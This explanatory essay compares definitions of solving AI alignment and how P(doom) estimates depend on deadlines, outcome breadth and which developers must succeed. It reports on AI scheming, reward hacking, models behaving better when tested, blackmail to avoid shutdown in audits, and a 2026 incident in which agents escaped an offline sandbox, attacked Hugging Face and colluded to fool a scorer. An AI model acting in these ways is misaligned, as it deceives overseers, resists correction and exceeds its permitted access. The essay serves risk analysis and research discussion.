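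The second, more serious reason is that Carlsmith's definition doesn't specify why the AIs behave well, so alignment would count as solved even if they did so only under constant surveillance and threat. The reader wanted it to also require that people avoid takeover without controlling AIs far more harshly than we would accept for humans today.

Carlsmith replied that safety nearly always depends on both what agents want and what they can do, as it does in human societies. He thinks alignment researchers have been too quick to assume that limiting an AI's options is hopeless. But he agreed that it sounds odd to call alignment solved when the AIs are like prisoners who would kill their guards at the first good opportunity. He wondered whether he should instead talk about solving the existential risk from power-seeking AI, since that is what he cares about. He didn't adopt the reader's extra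 requirement, partly because standards for treating humans may not be right for AIs if they turn out not to matter morally, or to need different things.

The objection affects how we should read an estimate, because someone who expects developers to contain hostile superintelligences and get useful work from them could report a high probability of solving alignment by Carlsmith's definition but a low one by the reader's definition.

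### The lowest and highest bars

Yudkowsky has described success criteria at both ends of the range. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) says he is not demanding perfection and writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks almost all the difficulty lies in reducing the chance that the AI kills everyone to below near-certainty, and that slightly more effort would then probably get it below 5%.

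This bar is higher than it first appears, because the AI also has to be useful. Yudkowsky wants it to carry out a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He says a sponge is safe, but building one doesn't stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later. He doesn't think a collective decision to hold off would be enough either, because it would only delay the problem unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely.

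In another way the bar is very low. An AI takeover that left survivors would count as solved alignment under a literal reading of Yudkowsky's sentence, though Carlsmith would count it as a failure. Greenblatt's estimates imply that about three quarters of takeovers would leave survivors, and his notes for Redwood Research consider the possibility that aliens would pay the AIs to keep people alive.

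Yudkowsky's highest bar is coherent extrapolated volition. In 2004 he described it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", in a passage that *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reprints. Under the fuller definition in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what people living now would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as the AI could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, but only where most people's wishes would then agree.

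For example, a friend might ask for orange juice when the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you expect your friend would ask for it if they could see inside. The AI would do the same for humanity as a whole. It would protect everyone from death if nearly everyone would want that after reflection, and it would leave pizza toppings alone because people would still disagree about them.

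Coherent extrapolated volition is meant for a developer who is extremely confident they can align an AI with a very complicated goal. Arbital recommends that the first advanced AI perform some limited task instead. So Yudkowsky's ideal differs from what he would have anyone attempt first.

### Why fragile values bring the two bars together

Someone who thinks human values are fragile may put the probability of avoiding catastrophe barely above that of solving alignment in full, though we might expect a large difference.

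The idea comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all our values but no desire to avoid repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything. Each has most of human morality but would still create a future that most of us would find pointless.

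By itself, this shows only that an AI with slightly wrong values would make a terrible ruler. Building one is catastrophic only if it would also end up ruling. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the rest of the argument, nobody can by default limit a superintelligence's options, rules such as "don't lie" won't hold it back, and it will resist anyone who tries to correct it or switch it off. It therefore pursues its long-term goals as hard as it can, and nobody can stop it. If those goals are even slightly wrong, the future loses nearly all its value. On this view, an imperfectly aligned AI would not stay safe.

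In an invented example, two people give complete alignment a 5% chance and assume that it would prevent catastrophe. The first believes the whole argument and thinks that without complete alignment there is a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Her total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 7%. The second puts that chance at 70%, so his total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7, or about 72%. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding catastrophe differ by 65 points, even though they agree about how hard it is to give an AI exactly the right values.

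Yudkowsky accepts that people could, in theory, avoid catastrophe without solving alignment in full. In *AGI Ruin* he describes two routes to a safe AI. The first is to build an AI that wants exactly what we would want on reflection, so that it never needs correcting. He considers human values far too complicated to teach an AI on the first try. The second is to build a corrigible AI, which has imperfect values but lets people correct it or shut it down. He thinks this looks somewhat less hopeless but still unworkable, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. He compares it to training a system on arithmetic until it has grasped the underlying principles and then trying to make it believe that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. He expects both routes to fail, so he gives even survival a low probability.

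Carlsmith doesn't take the steps of this argument for granted. He thinks that limiting a superintelligence's options will probably help, that building rules of conduct into its motivations probably will too, and that we shouldn't give up on being able to correct it. He also finds the most extreme version of fragility hard to believe. If optimising for any values not exactly like yours leads to disaster, then so would optimising for the values you'll hold when you're older.

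These are reasons for doubt, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that his essay refutes the argument. He still needs a substantial amount of alignment, because his superintelligences must want to help keep the next generation safe. That is a form of corrigibility, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to it. He gives up the benefits that depend on complete alignment, such as being able to tell an AI to rule the world without ever accepting correction.

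One critic argued online that Carlsmith had only postponed the problem. Even if one developer builds a safe superintelligence, the critic said, someone else can build a dangerous one, and preventing that forever would take a regime able to govern the whole world. If an AI ran that regime, it would still need the right values. This objection is about permanent safety, which Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem doesn't require.

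### Hubinger and Leike on how far alignment has come

People who share most of their beliefs can seem far apart when they disagree about what counts as success. In November 2025 Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic. Two months later Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, published *Alignment is not solved*, with the more hopeful subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". In his acknowledgements, Hubinger thanked Leike for feedback.

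Hubinger and Leike were both pleased with the models of the time. Hubinger called most of them "pretty well aligned", and would probably have chosen the coherent extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, over that of a median human. Leike pointed to automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, for instance by threatening to shut it down, and a third AI judges the result. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all done better in these audits during 2025. In Anthropic's models, "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, had fallen to essentially zero.

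Leike called these audits very imperfect. A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, though he thought this explained little of the improvement in Anthropic's models.

They also agreed that these results don't settle the superhuman case. Leike wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. He called alignment unsolved for models whose actions people can't follow. Hubinger likewise argued that people can find and fix a model's faults when they can check its work, but that a system smarter than its overseers may make mistakes too subtle for them to catch. Greenblatt told Transformer that once models are very superhuman, "lots of stuff starts breaking down".

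Hubinger's own numbers show why good behaviour in current models had reassured him only a little. In early 2024 he listed three ways in which training might produce a misaligned AI, with a probability that each would be catastrophic:

- Training a model to predict text could create a misaligned AI all by itself (5–10%).
- Further training by trial and error could bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate (10–15%).
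- Extensive training on long-term tasks, such as running a company, could reward seeking power and create an AI that hides its real goals (20–25%).

By late 2025 Hubinger had lowered his estimate for the first danger to 1–5%. He gave no new figures for the others, because he thought researchers had met only an easy version of the second and had barely met the third. He didn't combine the figures, and the dangers are probably not independent. If they were, the midpoints of his 2024 ranges would give about a 37% chance that at least one is catastrophic. Lowering the first to 3% would reduce that to about 34%, because most of the risk he described was in situations that hadn't yet come up.

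He compared the possible difficulty of the whole problem to feats such as building a steam engine or landing on the Moon, using a scale drawn by his colleague Chris Olah. On that scale, alignment is as hard as building a steam engine if it only means training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, and in that case he expected Anthropic to succeed. He thought there was a substantial chance that it is closer in difficulty to the Apollo programme.

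Hubinger still sounded worried in September 2026. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In the same exchange, according to Ali (2026), he gave his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. This is consistent with his praise for the models of 2025, because that praise was about systems that people could still oversee.

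### How Leike lowers the bar

Leike was more optimistic partly because he had set himself an easier task. He thought researchers needed to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it even more than they trust themselves. He wrote that "our job is not to align superintelligence directly". People can read and check a human-level researcher's work, especially in their own field. Leike also argued that if humans could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI of the same ability could too.

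Leike had been pursuing this plan since at least 2023, when he and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team. They gave themselves four years to align superintelligence by first building a trustworthy automated researcher and then having it solve the rest (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). By January 2026, Leike thought such a researcher was "in sight". Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and had passed the team's interview on research brainstorming.

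Reaching Leike's target would not solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense, since no superintelligence would exist yet. Suppose someone puts the chance of building a trustworthy automated researcher at 80%, and the chance that it then works out how to align superintelligence in time at 50%. If there is no other route, their probability of solving alignment is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same person could say "we" have an 80% chance of success and mean only the first step.

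Hubinger called the plan "very good" but didn't think it lets people leave the hard parts to the AI. Automation will arrive gradually, so humans may still be doing much of the work when the hard problems appear. Aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of them. People who haven't studied those problems won't know what to ask of the AI or how to judge its answers. And if companies are racing each other, the AI may not have enough time.

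Another alignment researcher argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that current models aren't yet aligned well enough to take over the research, because developers haven't fully solved dishonesty or reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating at the task).

Anthropic has since tested parts of the plan. In April 2026, *Automated Alignment Researchers* studied Claude agents working on how to oversee smarter models. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested whether agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could fix known faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one at a time. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. This is good evidence for Leike's claim that AI can do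 alignment research when progress is measurable. Benchmarks chosen in advance measured whether each fix worked, so the experiment didn't test whether agents can be trusted on questions where the only check is unreliable human judgement.

### The problem of shared mistakes

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute think the plan could fail on those questions even if the automated researchers are honest. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they imagine a chain in which each generation of AI helps judge whether the next is safe. Each step ends with an estimate of alignment success, the probability that the next AI isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They worry that this estimate could look well supported but be badly wrong.

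In their main example, an AI writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To use invented numbers, suppose we start with a 50% probability of scheming and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten halvings bring the odds to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose that, even after reading the papers, we think there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the probability of scheming is still 50%. The overall probability is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 10%. That is a hundred times higher, even if the papers contain no mistakes other than the shared theory.

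Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots. Training on human approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that no human would, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file that the tested model can read. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such errors, but in alignment people may discover them only after releasing a dangerous AI.

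Leike had suggested asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times. A commenter on his post replied that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, which doesn't happen when one model does all the work. Copies of that model would catch random errors when replicating a result, but could repeat a shared error every time. The commenter also argued that people can't simply check the judgement calls separately, because every stage of the research involves them, even choosing which results to plot.

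In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith suggests that AIs start with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, do a huge amount of it, and use the results to help automate the more conceptual research safely. He thinks this has "a real shot", provided that people learn to evaluate the conceptual work and that scheming AIs don't sabotage it. Bowkis and colleagues' objection applies mainly to the conceptual work, which includes deciding whether the experiments measure alignment at all.

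## Success by a date, success in time and success for good

Published estimates differ partly because they have different deadlines. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and sets no date. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for the next ten years. A constant risk of 10% per decade would accumulate to 50% after about 66 years, so Irving and Hubinger may agree completely, but they may also disagree a great deal, for instance if Irving expects most of the danger before 2036.

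An estimate of success can be the probability that humanity reaches a given year without a catastrophe, that somebody solves alignment before anyone builds superintelligence, or that humanity stays safe for good. The same beliefs can lead to very different probabilities for these three outcomes.

### How risk builds up over time

Suppose that in every year there is a fixed probability *h* of catastrophe, provided that none has happened yet. Humanity gets through *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*, so the cumulative risk is

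P(catastrophe within *t* years) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

A risk of 0.5% a year comes to about 5% over 10 years, 31% over 75 years (roughly until 2100) and 99% over 1,000 years. Someone with this view could report a chance of success of 95%, 69% or less than 1%, depending on the period.

Hinton's numbers, which seem to jump around, may partly reflect this. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, quote him giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, and also giving "the existential threat" more than 50%, with no deadline. A constant 10% every 20 years passes 50% after about 130 years. (He may also have meant something broader than extinction the second time.)

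A constant rate makes sense for asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one century as in the next. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated in one transition, when AI first becomes capable of taking over. If humanity gets through it with reliable methods, or with trustworthy AIs that help keep later ones safe, the yearly risk might fall close to zero. For example, if the only danger is a 20% chance of catastrophe during a transition 20 to 30 years from now, the risk is 20% over 30 years and still 20% over 1,000. Extrapolating from the 30-year figure at a constant rate would give a risk of more than 99.9% over 1,000 years.

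The formula can also mislead people who believe in a constant rate but don't know what it is. Suppose you think the risk is either zero or 1% a year, with equal probability. Your risk for the first year is 0.5%, the same as before, but your risk over 1,000 years is only about 50%, because you think there is a 50% chance that the yearly risk is zero.

| Belief about the yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 75 years | Over 1,000 years |
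|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% every year | 5% | 31% | 99% |
| Either 0% or 1% every year, equally likely | 5% | 26% | 50% |
| One transition in 20 to 30 years, with a 20% risk | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Published estimates often don't fit a constant annual risk. Christiano's September 2026 estimates for loss of control, 4% over one year and 15% over three, imply that he expected the risk to rise, since 4% a year would come to only about 11.5% over three years. The medians in a 2021 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 5% within 50 years and 10% at any time, suggest a later decline, because at a constant rate the total risk would pass 10% after about a century and keep rising.

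### Solving alignment before superintelligence arrives

For someone who thinks an unaligned superintelligence would be fatal, alignment has to be solved before anybody builds a superintelligence, whenever that is. "Solved" then has to mean having a method that will work. Nobody can meet Carlsmith's definition before a superintelligence exists, because it requires that someone already has safe use of one.

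We can treat this as a race between two uncertain dates. Suppose that people expect to wait 10 years on average for a solution to alignment and 5 years on average for superintelligence. Suppose also that both waiting times are exponential, which means that the event is just as likely to happen next year however long people have already waited. The solution then arrives at a rate of 1/10 per year and superintelligence at a rate of 1/5, so

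P(alignment first) = (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/5) = 1/3

In any short period superintelligence is twice as likely to arrive as the solution, so the solution comes first only one time in three. Yet the same assumptions give a 63% chance of a solution within 10 years, a 99% chance within 50, and certainty in the long run. A researcher could truthfully say that alignment will almost certainly be solved and also that the odds are two to one against solving it in time. (The long-run certainty requires that people are still around to do the work after losing the race.)

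The one-third estimate depends on several assumptions that may be wrong. Exponential waiting times leave out accumulated progress, although a field that has worked on a problem for nine years is usually closer to solving it than one that has just started. They also make both dates very uncertain, and alignment could come first only because of that uncertainty. If the solution were certain to take 10 years and superintelligence 5, the probability would be zero.

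The calculation also treats the two dates as independent, but better AI could speed up alignment research, as Leike's plan requires. If it halved both average waits, to 5 years for alignment and 2.5 for superintelligence, the chance of solving alignment within 10 years would rise from 63% to about 86%, but the chance of solving it first would still be one in three. That chance rises only if alignment research speeds up more than progress toward superintelligence does.

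They also improve if superintelligence is delayed. Suppose an effective ban prevents it for five years, after which the race continues as before. There is a 39% chance that researchers find the solution during the ban, and they win the race in a third of the remaining 61% of cases, for a total of about 60%. This assumes that they make progress just as fast during the ban, which is doubtful if they need to experiment on the systems it forbids.

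Humanity might avoid catastrophe even if superintelligence arrives before alignment is solved, since people might contain a misaligned system or be lucky with its goals. But solving alignment first doesn't guarantee safety, because somebody could build a superintelligence without using the solution. If alignment has a 1/3 chance of coming first, and humanity avoids catastrophe in 90% of the cases where it does and 40% of the cases where it doesn't, the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.4, or about 57%.

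### The forecast of AI progress inside every date

Anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe by a certain year is also making a forecast about when dangerous AI will exist. If the catastrophe can't happen until somebody builds superintelligence, then for any year *T*

P(catastrophe by *T*) = P(built by *T*) × P(catastrophe by *T*, given built by *T*)

Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives, whenever that is. If she gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2100, her estimate of the risk is 2% by 2030, 10% by 2040 and 18% by 2100. A colleague who agrees with the 20% but expects slower progress, and gives superintelligence only a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, would put the risk by 2040 at 2%. His estimate for 2040 is a fifth of hers only because they disagree about when superintelligence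 will arrive.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict distant events, AI experts' probabilities of extinction from AI were much more spread out for 2030 and 2050 than for 2100. This may be partly because experts who disagree about the pace of progress will give different answers for a near deadline even if they agree about the danger.

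Greenblatt tried to separate these questions for Joshua Achiam of OpenAI. He understood Achiam to give only about a one-in-a-million chance that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) kills all humans by 2032, and listed four possible reasons:

- Nobody will have built AGI by then. (Greenblatt meant AI that can replace top human experts at most non-physical tasks.)
- AGI wouldn't be powerful enough to take over, and the much smarter systems that could do so won't exist by then.
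- Misalignment will cause problems, but nothing as bad as extinction or a takeover.
- A takeover is plausible but wouldn't kill everyone.

We can turn these into four conditions that must all hold for everyone to die by 2032: the AI exists, is powerful enough, takes over, and leaves no survivors. Someone could reach one in a million by giving each condition about a 3% chance, given that the earlier ones hold. They could also give one condition a one-in-a-million chance and treat the rest as certain. Slow progress alone is unlikely to explain the estimate, because if AGI built by 2032 had a 10% chance of killing everyone by the deadline, the probability of building it by then would have to be one in 100,000.

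Greenblatt then asked for the probability of a violent takeover by misaligned AI, given that AGI exists by 2032. "Violent" meant only that people die or are harmed. Unlike the original question, this one assumes AGI arrives and doesn't require that everyone dies. The date now applies to building AGI rather than to the catastrophe, so later takeovers by more powerful systems also count. Someone who answered one in a million to the original question could consistently answer 10% to this one.

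On Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, Buterin put the chance of doom at 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9%. He had written in November 2023 that his p(doom) was "around 0.1". The two podcast estimates also differ in more than the date, because doom includes outcomes with survivors. They leave at most 3 percentage points for extinction after 2050 and doom with survivors at any date combined. The forum commenter's 60% and 10% leave 50 points for the same futures.

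The commenter objected partly because powerful AI might not exist before 2040. If it arrived in 2045 and killed everyone in 2054, that would count as doom but not as extinction by 2050. Buterin's numbers imply that such a delay is unlikely.

In support, the commenter cited Christiano's 2023 estimates, but those cover the ten years after powerful AI arrives. Turning them into an estimate for 2050 requires a forecast of when it will arrive. Christiano gave a 20% chance that most people would die in those ten years, and the commenter guessed that everyone would die in less than 70% of those cases. Using 70% as the figure, the chance of extinction within ten years of powerful AI is 14%. If powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, the chance of extinction by 2050 is between 7% and 14%. That range includes both Buterin's 9% and the commenter's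 10%.

### Sceptics and concerned forecasters over 1,000 years

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that informed people disagree so much about AI risk partly because of timing. In April and May 2023, their team at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and the other two were domain experts. The concerned group were all domain experts, whom the team recruited through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

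The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and debating online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

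Josh Rosenberg wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the team first wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes unrecoverable dystopias and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They dropped it because they couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding when either had happened. As a result, a future in which AIs permanently rule over eight billion comfortable people didn't count as a catastrophe.

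The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. By then each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

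The groups also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would bring them closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

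One participant suggested asking about longer periods and a wider set of bad outcomes. The set included extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The medians were much closer:

| Outcome and period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
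| Any of the wider set, 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any of the wider set, 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The periods don't add up to the totals because these are medians, and the middle forecaster can be a different person for each question.)

The estimates in the table differ in both outcome and time horizon. The concerned group's estimate is about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, less than 5 times theirs for the wider set by 2100, and only a third higher over 1,000 years. Broadening the outcome removes most of the gap when it is measured as a ratio, but widens it from 20 to 27 percentage points. The longer horizon then cuts it to 10 points.

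80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. Their 30% estimate includes futures in which billions of people survive but are miserable, so it is not a probability of extinction.

The medians also suggest how each group thought the danger would change over time. If we convert them into rough yearly risks for a world that has escaped so far, the concerned group's risk is about 0.6% a year until 2100, 0.05% in the following century and 0.002% after that, which looks like a single dangerous transition. The sceptics' risk is much closer to constant, at about 0.1% a year until 2100, slightly higher in the following century and 0.03% after that.

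The sceptics and the concerned group nearly agreed about when powerful AI would arrive, so the sceptics' lower estimates of existential catastrophe don't simply reflect an expectation of slower progress. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. Dividing each group's estimate of existential catastrophe by that chance gives about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, almost as far apart as the original estimates.

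They disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". Sceptics argued that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might not deploy powerful AI widely, either because it was too expensive or because they chose not to. One sceptic would have given a very different estimate of the risk for the centuries after 2100.

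Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so 0.12% and 20% don't show how far apart experts usually are. The forecasts also date from spring 2023, and AI has advanced a lot since then. Many participants in both groups stressed their uncertainty about the distant future. The thousand-year numbers are most useful as evidence of how people think the danger is spread over time.

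### Does control have to hold forever?

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asked Yampolskiy how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation, and Yampolskiy replied, "What's the timeframe?" Fridman suggested 100 years. He had introduced Yampolskiy as someone who puts the probability that AGI will "eventually" destroy civilisation at 99.99% or higher, but Business Insider reported the estimate as 99.9% within 100 years. Both figures are close to 100%, but only the second has a deadline.

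Yampolskiy argues that controlling superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Developers may do a good job with the next few models, but the systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and some people will want to misuse them. Defenders have to protect everything because an attacker needs only one weakness. People can recover from an ordinary hack by changing a password, but they can't recover from extinction. The most complex software ever written would therefore have to work on the first try and stay free of bugs for 100 years or more.

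He accepts that people can "keep up for a while", so his estimate of the yearly risk must rise over time. A constant yearly risk of about 6.7% would give a total risk of 50% after ten years and 99.9% after a century. He expects the gap between human and AI abilities to grow until nobody can defend against AI, so he would rather people didn't build general superintelligence at all.

Fridman objected that there is a big leap from software doing something unintended to software killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that today's failures do limited damage only because today's systems have limited abilities. This is a good reason to expect more serious failures, but it doesn't show that every bug in a superintelligence would be fatal, as a standard of zero bugs assumes.

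The comparison with perpetual motion is also too strong. A perpetual motion machine would break the laws of physics, but humanity can have a good chance of surviving indefinitely if the annual risk falls fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. If the risk starts at 0.5% a year and shrinks by 5% every year, the total risk over all future time is just under 10%. Even a slower decline can be enough in practice. Suppose the risk is 0.5% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, but the cumulative risk takes about 10^60 years to reach 50%, and the last stars will have burned out by then.

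Yampolskiy and Carlsmith disagree about whether the risk will fall. Yampolskiy thinks each improvement in AI makes control harder. Carlsmith hopes that safe superintelligences will help people keep the next generation of AI safe, so he can aim for near-term safety without first securing permanent safety. An estimate for the first few decades covers most of the risk if Carlsmith is right, because those decades are the hardest, but leaves most of it out if Yampolskiy is right.

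### Surviving for thousands of years

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) ask how humanity could survive AI for a few thousand years, a much longer period than Yampolskiy's century. By their definition, humanity doesn't survive if people die out, if their numbers fall drastically for thousands of years, or if they lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. Humanity can still count as surviving under an AI government that leaves people a good deal of personal freedom.

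The three philosophers describe four ways to survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does exist, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable any system whose goals would. Each is a layer of protection, and AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. P(doom) is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each calculated assuming the earlier layers have failed.

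If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, P(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. It rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Cappelen and colleagues think the 90% estimate is unreasonably confident and that P(doom) is significant, "say at least 5%".

The long horizon makes every layer less reliable. A shortage of training data might hold AI back for decades, but it is a poor reason to expect a barrier lasting millennia. A ban with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year has a 98% chance of lasting 25 years but only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000. Cappelen and colleagues mention that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build, but these effects have so far lasted less than a century. A reader who estimates the four probabilities with the next few decades in mind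 will get a P(doom) for those decades, even if the paper's question is about millennia.

They are most pessimistic about overseeing AI that wants to destroy us. Every safeguard depends on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up over thousands of years unless they are perfectly correlated. If developers release a new generation of AI every ten years, and each has a 1% chance of escaping control and destroying humanity, the total risk over 3,000 years (300 generations) is 95%.

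One objection is that better AI can also make AI safer. If each generation were 10% less risky than the one before, the total risk would be only about 10%, however many generations followed. Cappelen and colleagues answer that new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to control them, and that the risk from these dangerous periods will add up over a long enough time. They also expect developers to respond to safe systems by building more powerful ones. Danger might plausibly keep returning for these reasons, but destruction becomes nearly certain only if the dangerous periods don't become rarer or milder fast enough.

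Svarc objects in *Defending Alignment* that a conflict of goals needn't end in destruction. Nation-states seek power and have goals that conflict with many people's, but that alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity. Wanting some power is also different from wanting as much as possible at any cost. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states are restrained by the damage their rivals could do to them, and that this restraint may not work between people and a superintelligence. They add that states also pose a serious risk of causing extinction-level catastrophes over thousands of years.

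That last point complicates their own estimate, because AI can't destroy humanity if something else already has. A risk of 0.1% a year from AI alone comes to 95% over 3,000 years. If nuclear war and all other dangers add another 0.1% a year, the probability that AI destroys humanity falls to about 50%, because something else is equally likely to do so first. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller calculation would have to allow for this.

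The philosopher Leonard Dung raised a different problem, which is that the estimate may leave out some ways to survive, such as aligned AIs holding misaligned ones in check. Multiplying the probabilities that the four listed ways fail therefore gives an upper bound on P(doom). In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are happy to add a fifth survival story, but they doubt they have overlooked enough to make the estimate much too high.

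A long horizon captures slow failures that an earlier deadline would miss. Cappelen and colleagues describe fairly weak AIs that cause human extinction over hundreds of years. In a scenario from an online forum, developers align AI almost perfectly and it deceives no one. People retire and leave nearly all decisions to AIs, which are content to serve them at first. The AIs' values then drift until they decide to stop listening. The forum writer thought this could take years or decades, but it could also take much longer. If the AIs stopped listening in 2101, the outcome would still count as a success in an estimate of success by 2100.

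## Success at the leading lab versus success by every developer

Even an estimate with a clear deadline may not say which developers have to succeed. If an AI counts as aligned when it tries to do what its operators want, at least four different events could count as success:

- The leading lab aligns its own system.
- At least one developer aligns its system.
- Every developer able to build dangerous AI aligns its system.
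- No developer's failure leads to catastrophe.

If every developer succeeds, the leading lab does too, so universal success can't be more likely than success at the leading lab. Universal success also rules out a catastrophe caused by alignment failure. Success at the leading lab alone doesn't, because a rival's AI could still take over. Even if every developer failed, people could avoid a catastrophe by shutting the misaligned systems down in time.

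Humanity can survive misaligned AI if no failure becomes a catastrophe. One misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe if it can take over, however many obedient ones exist. But a misaligned system does no lasting harm if it is too weak to take over or if somebody stops it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a small example in which OpenAI failed to control its agents but no catastrophe followed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that should have kept them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

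### Five developers with a 90% chance each

Suppose that five developers can build dangerous AI and that each has a 90% chance of aligning its system. The chance that all five succeed depends on how much they tend to fail together. If their outcomes are independent, the chance is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If their outcomes are perfectly correlated, they all succeed or all fail, and the chance is 90%. The lowest possible chance is 50%, which occurs if no two developers can fail together, because their five 10% chances of failure then add up to a 50% chance that one of them fails.

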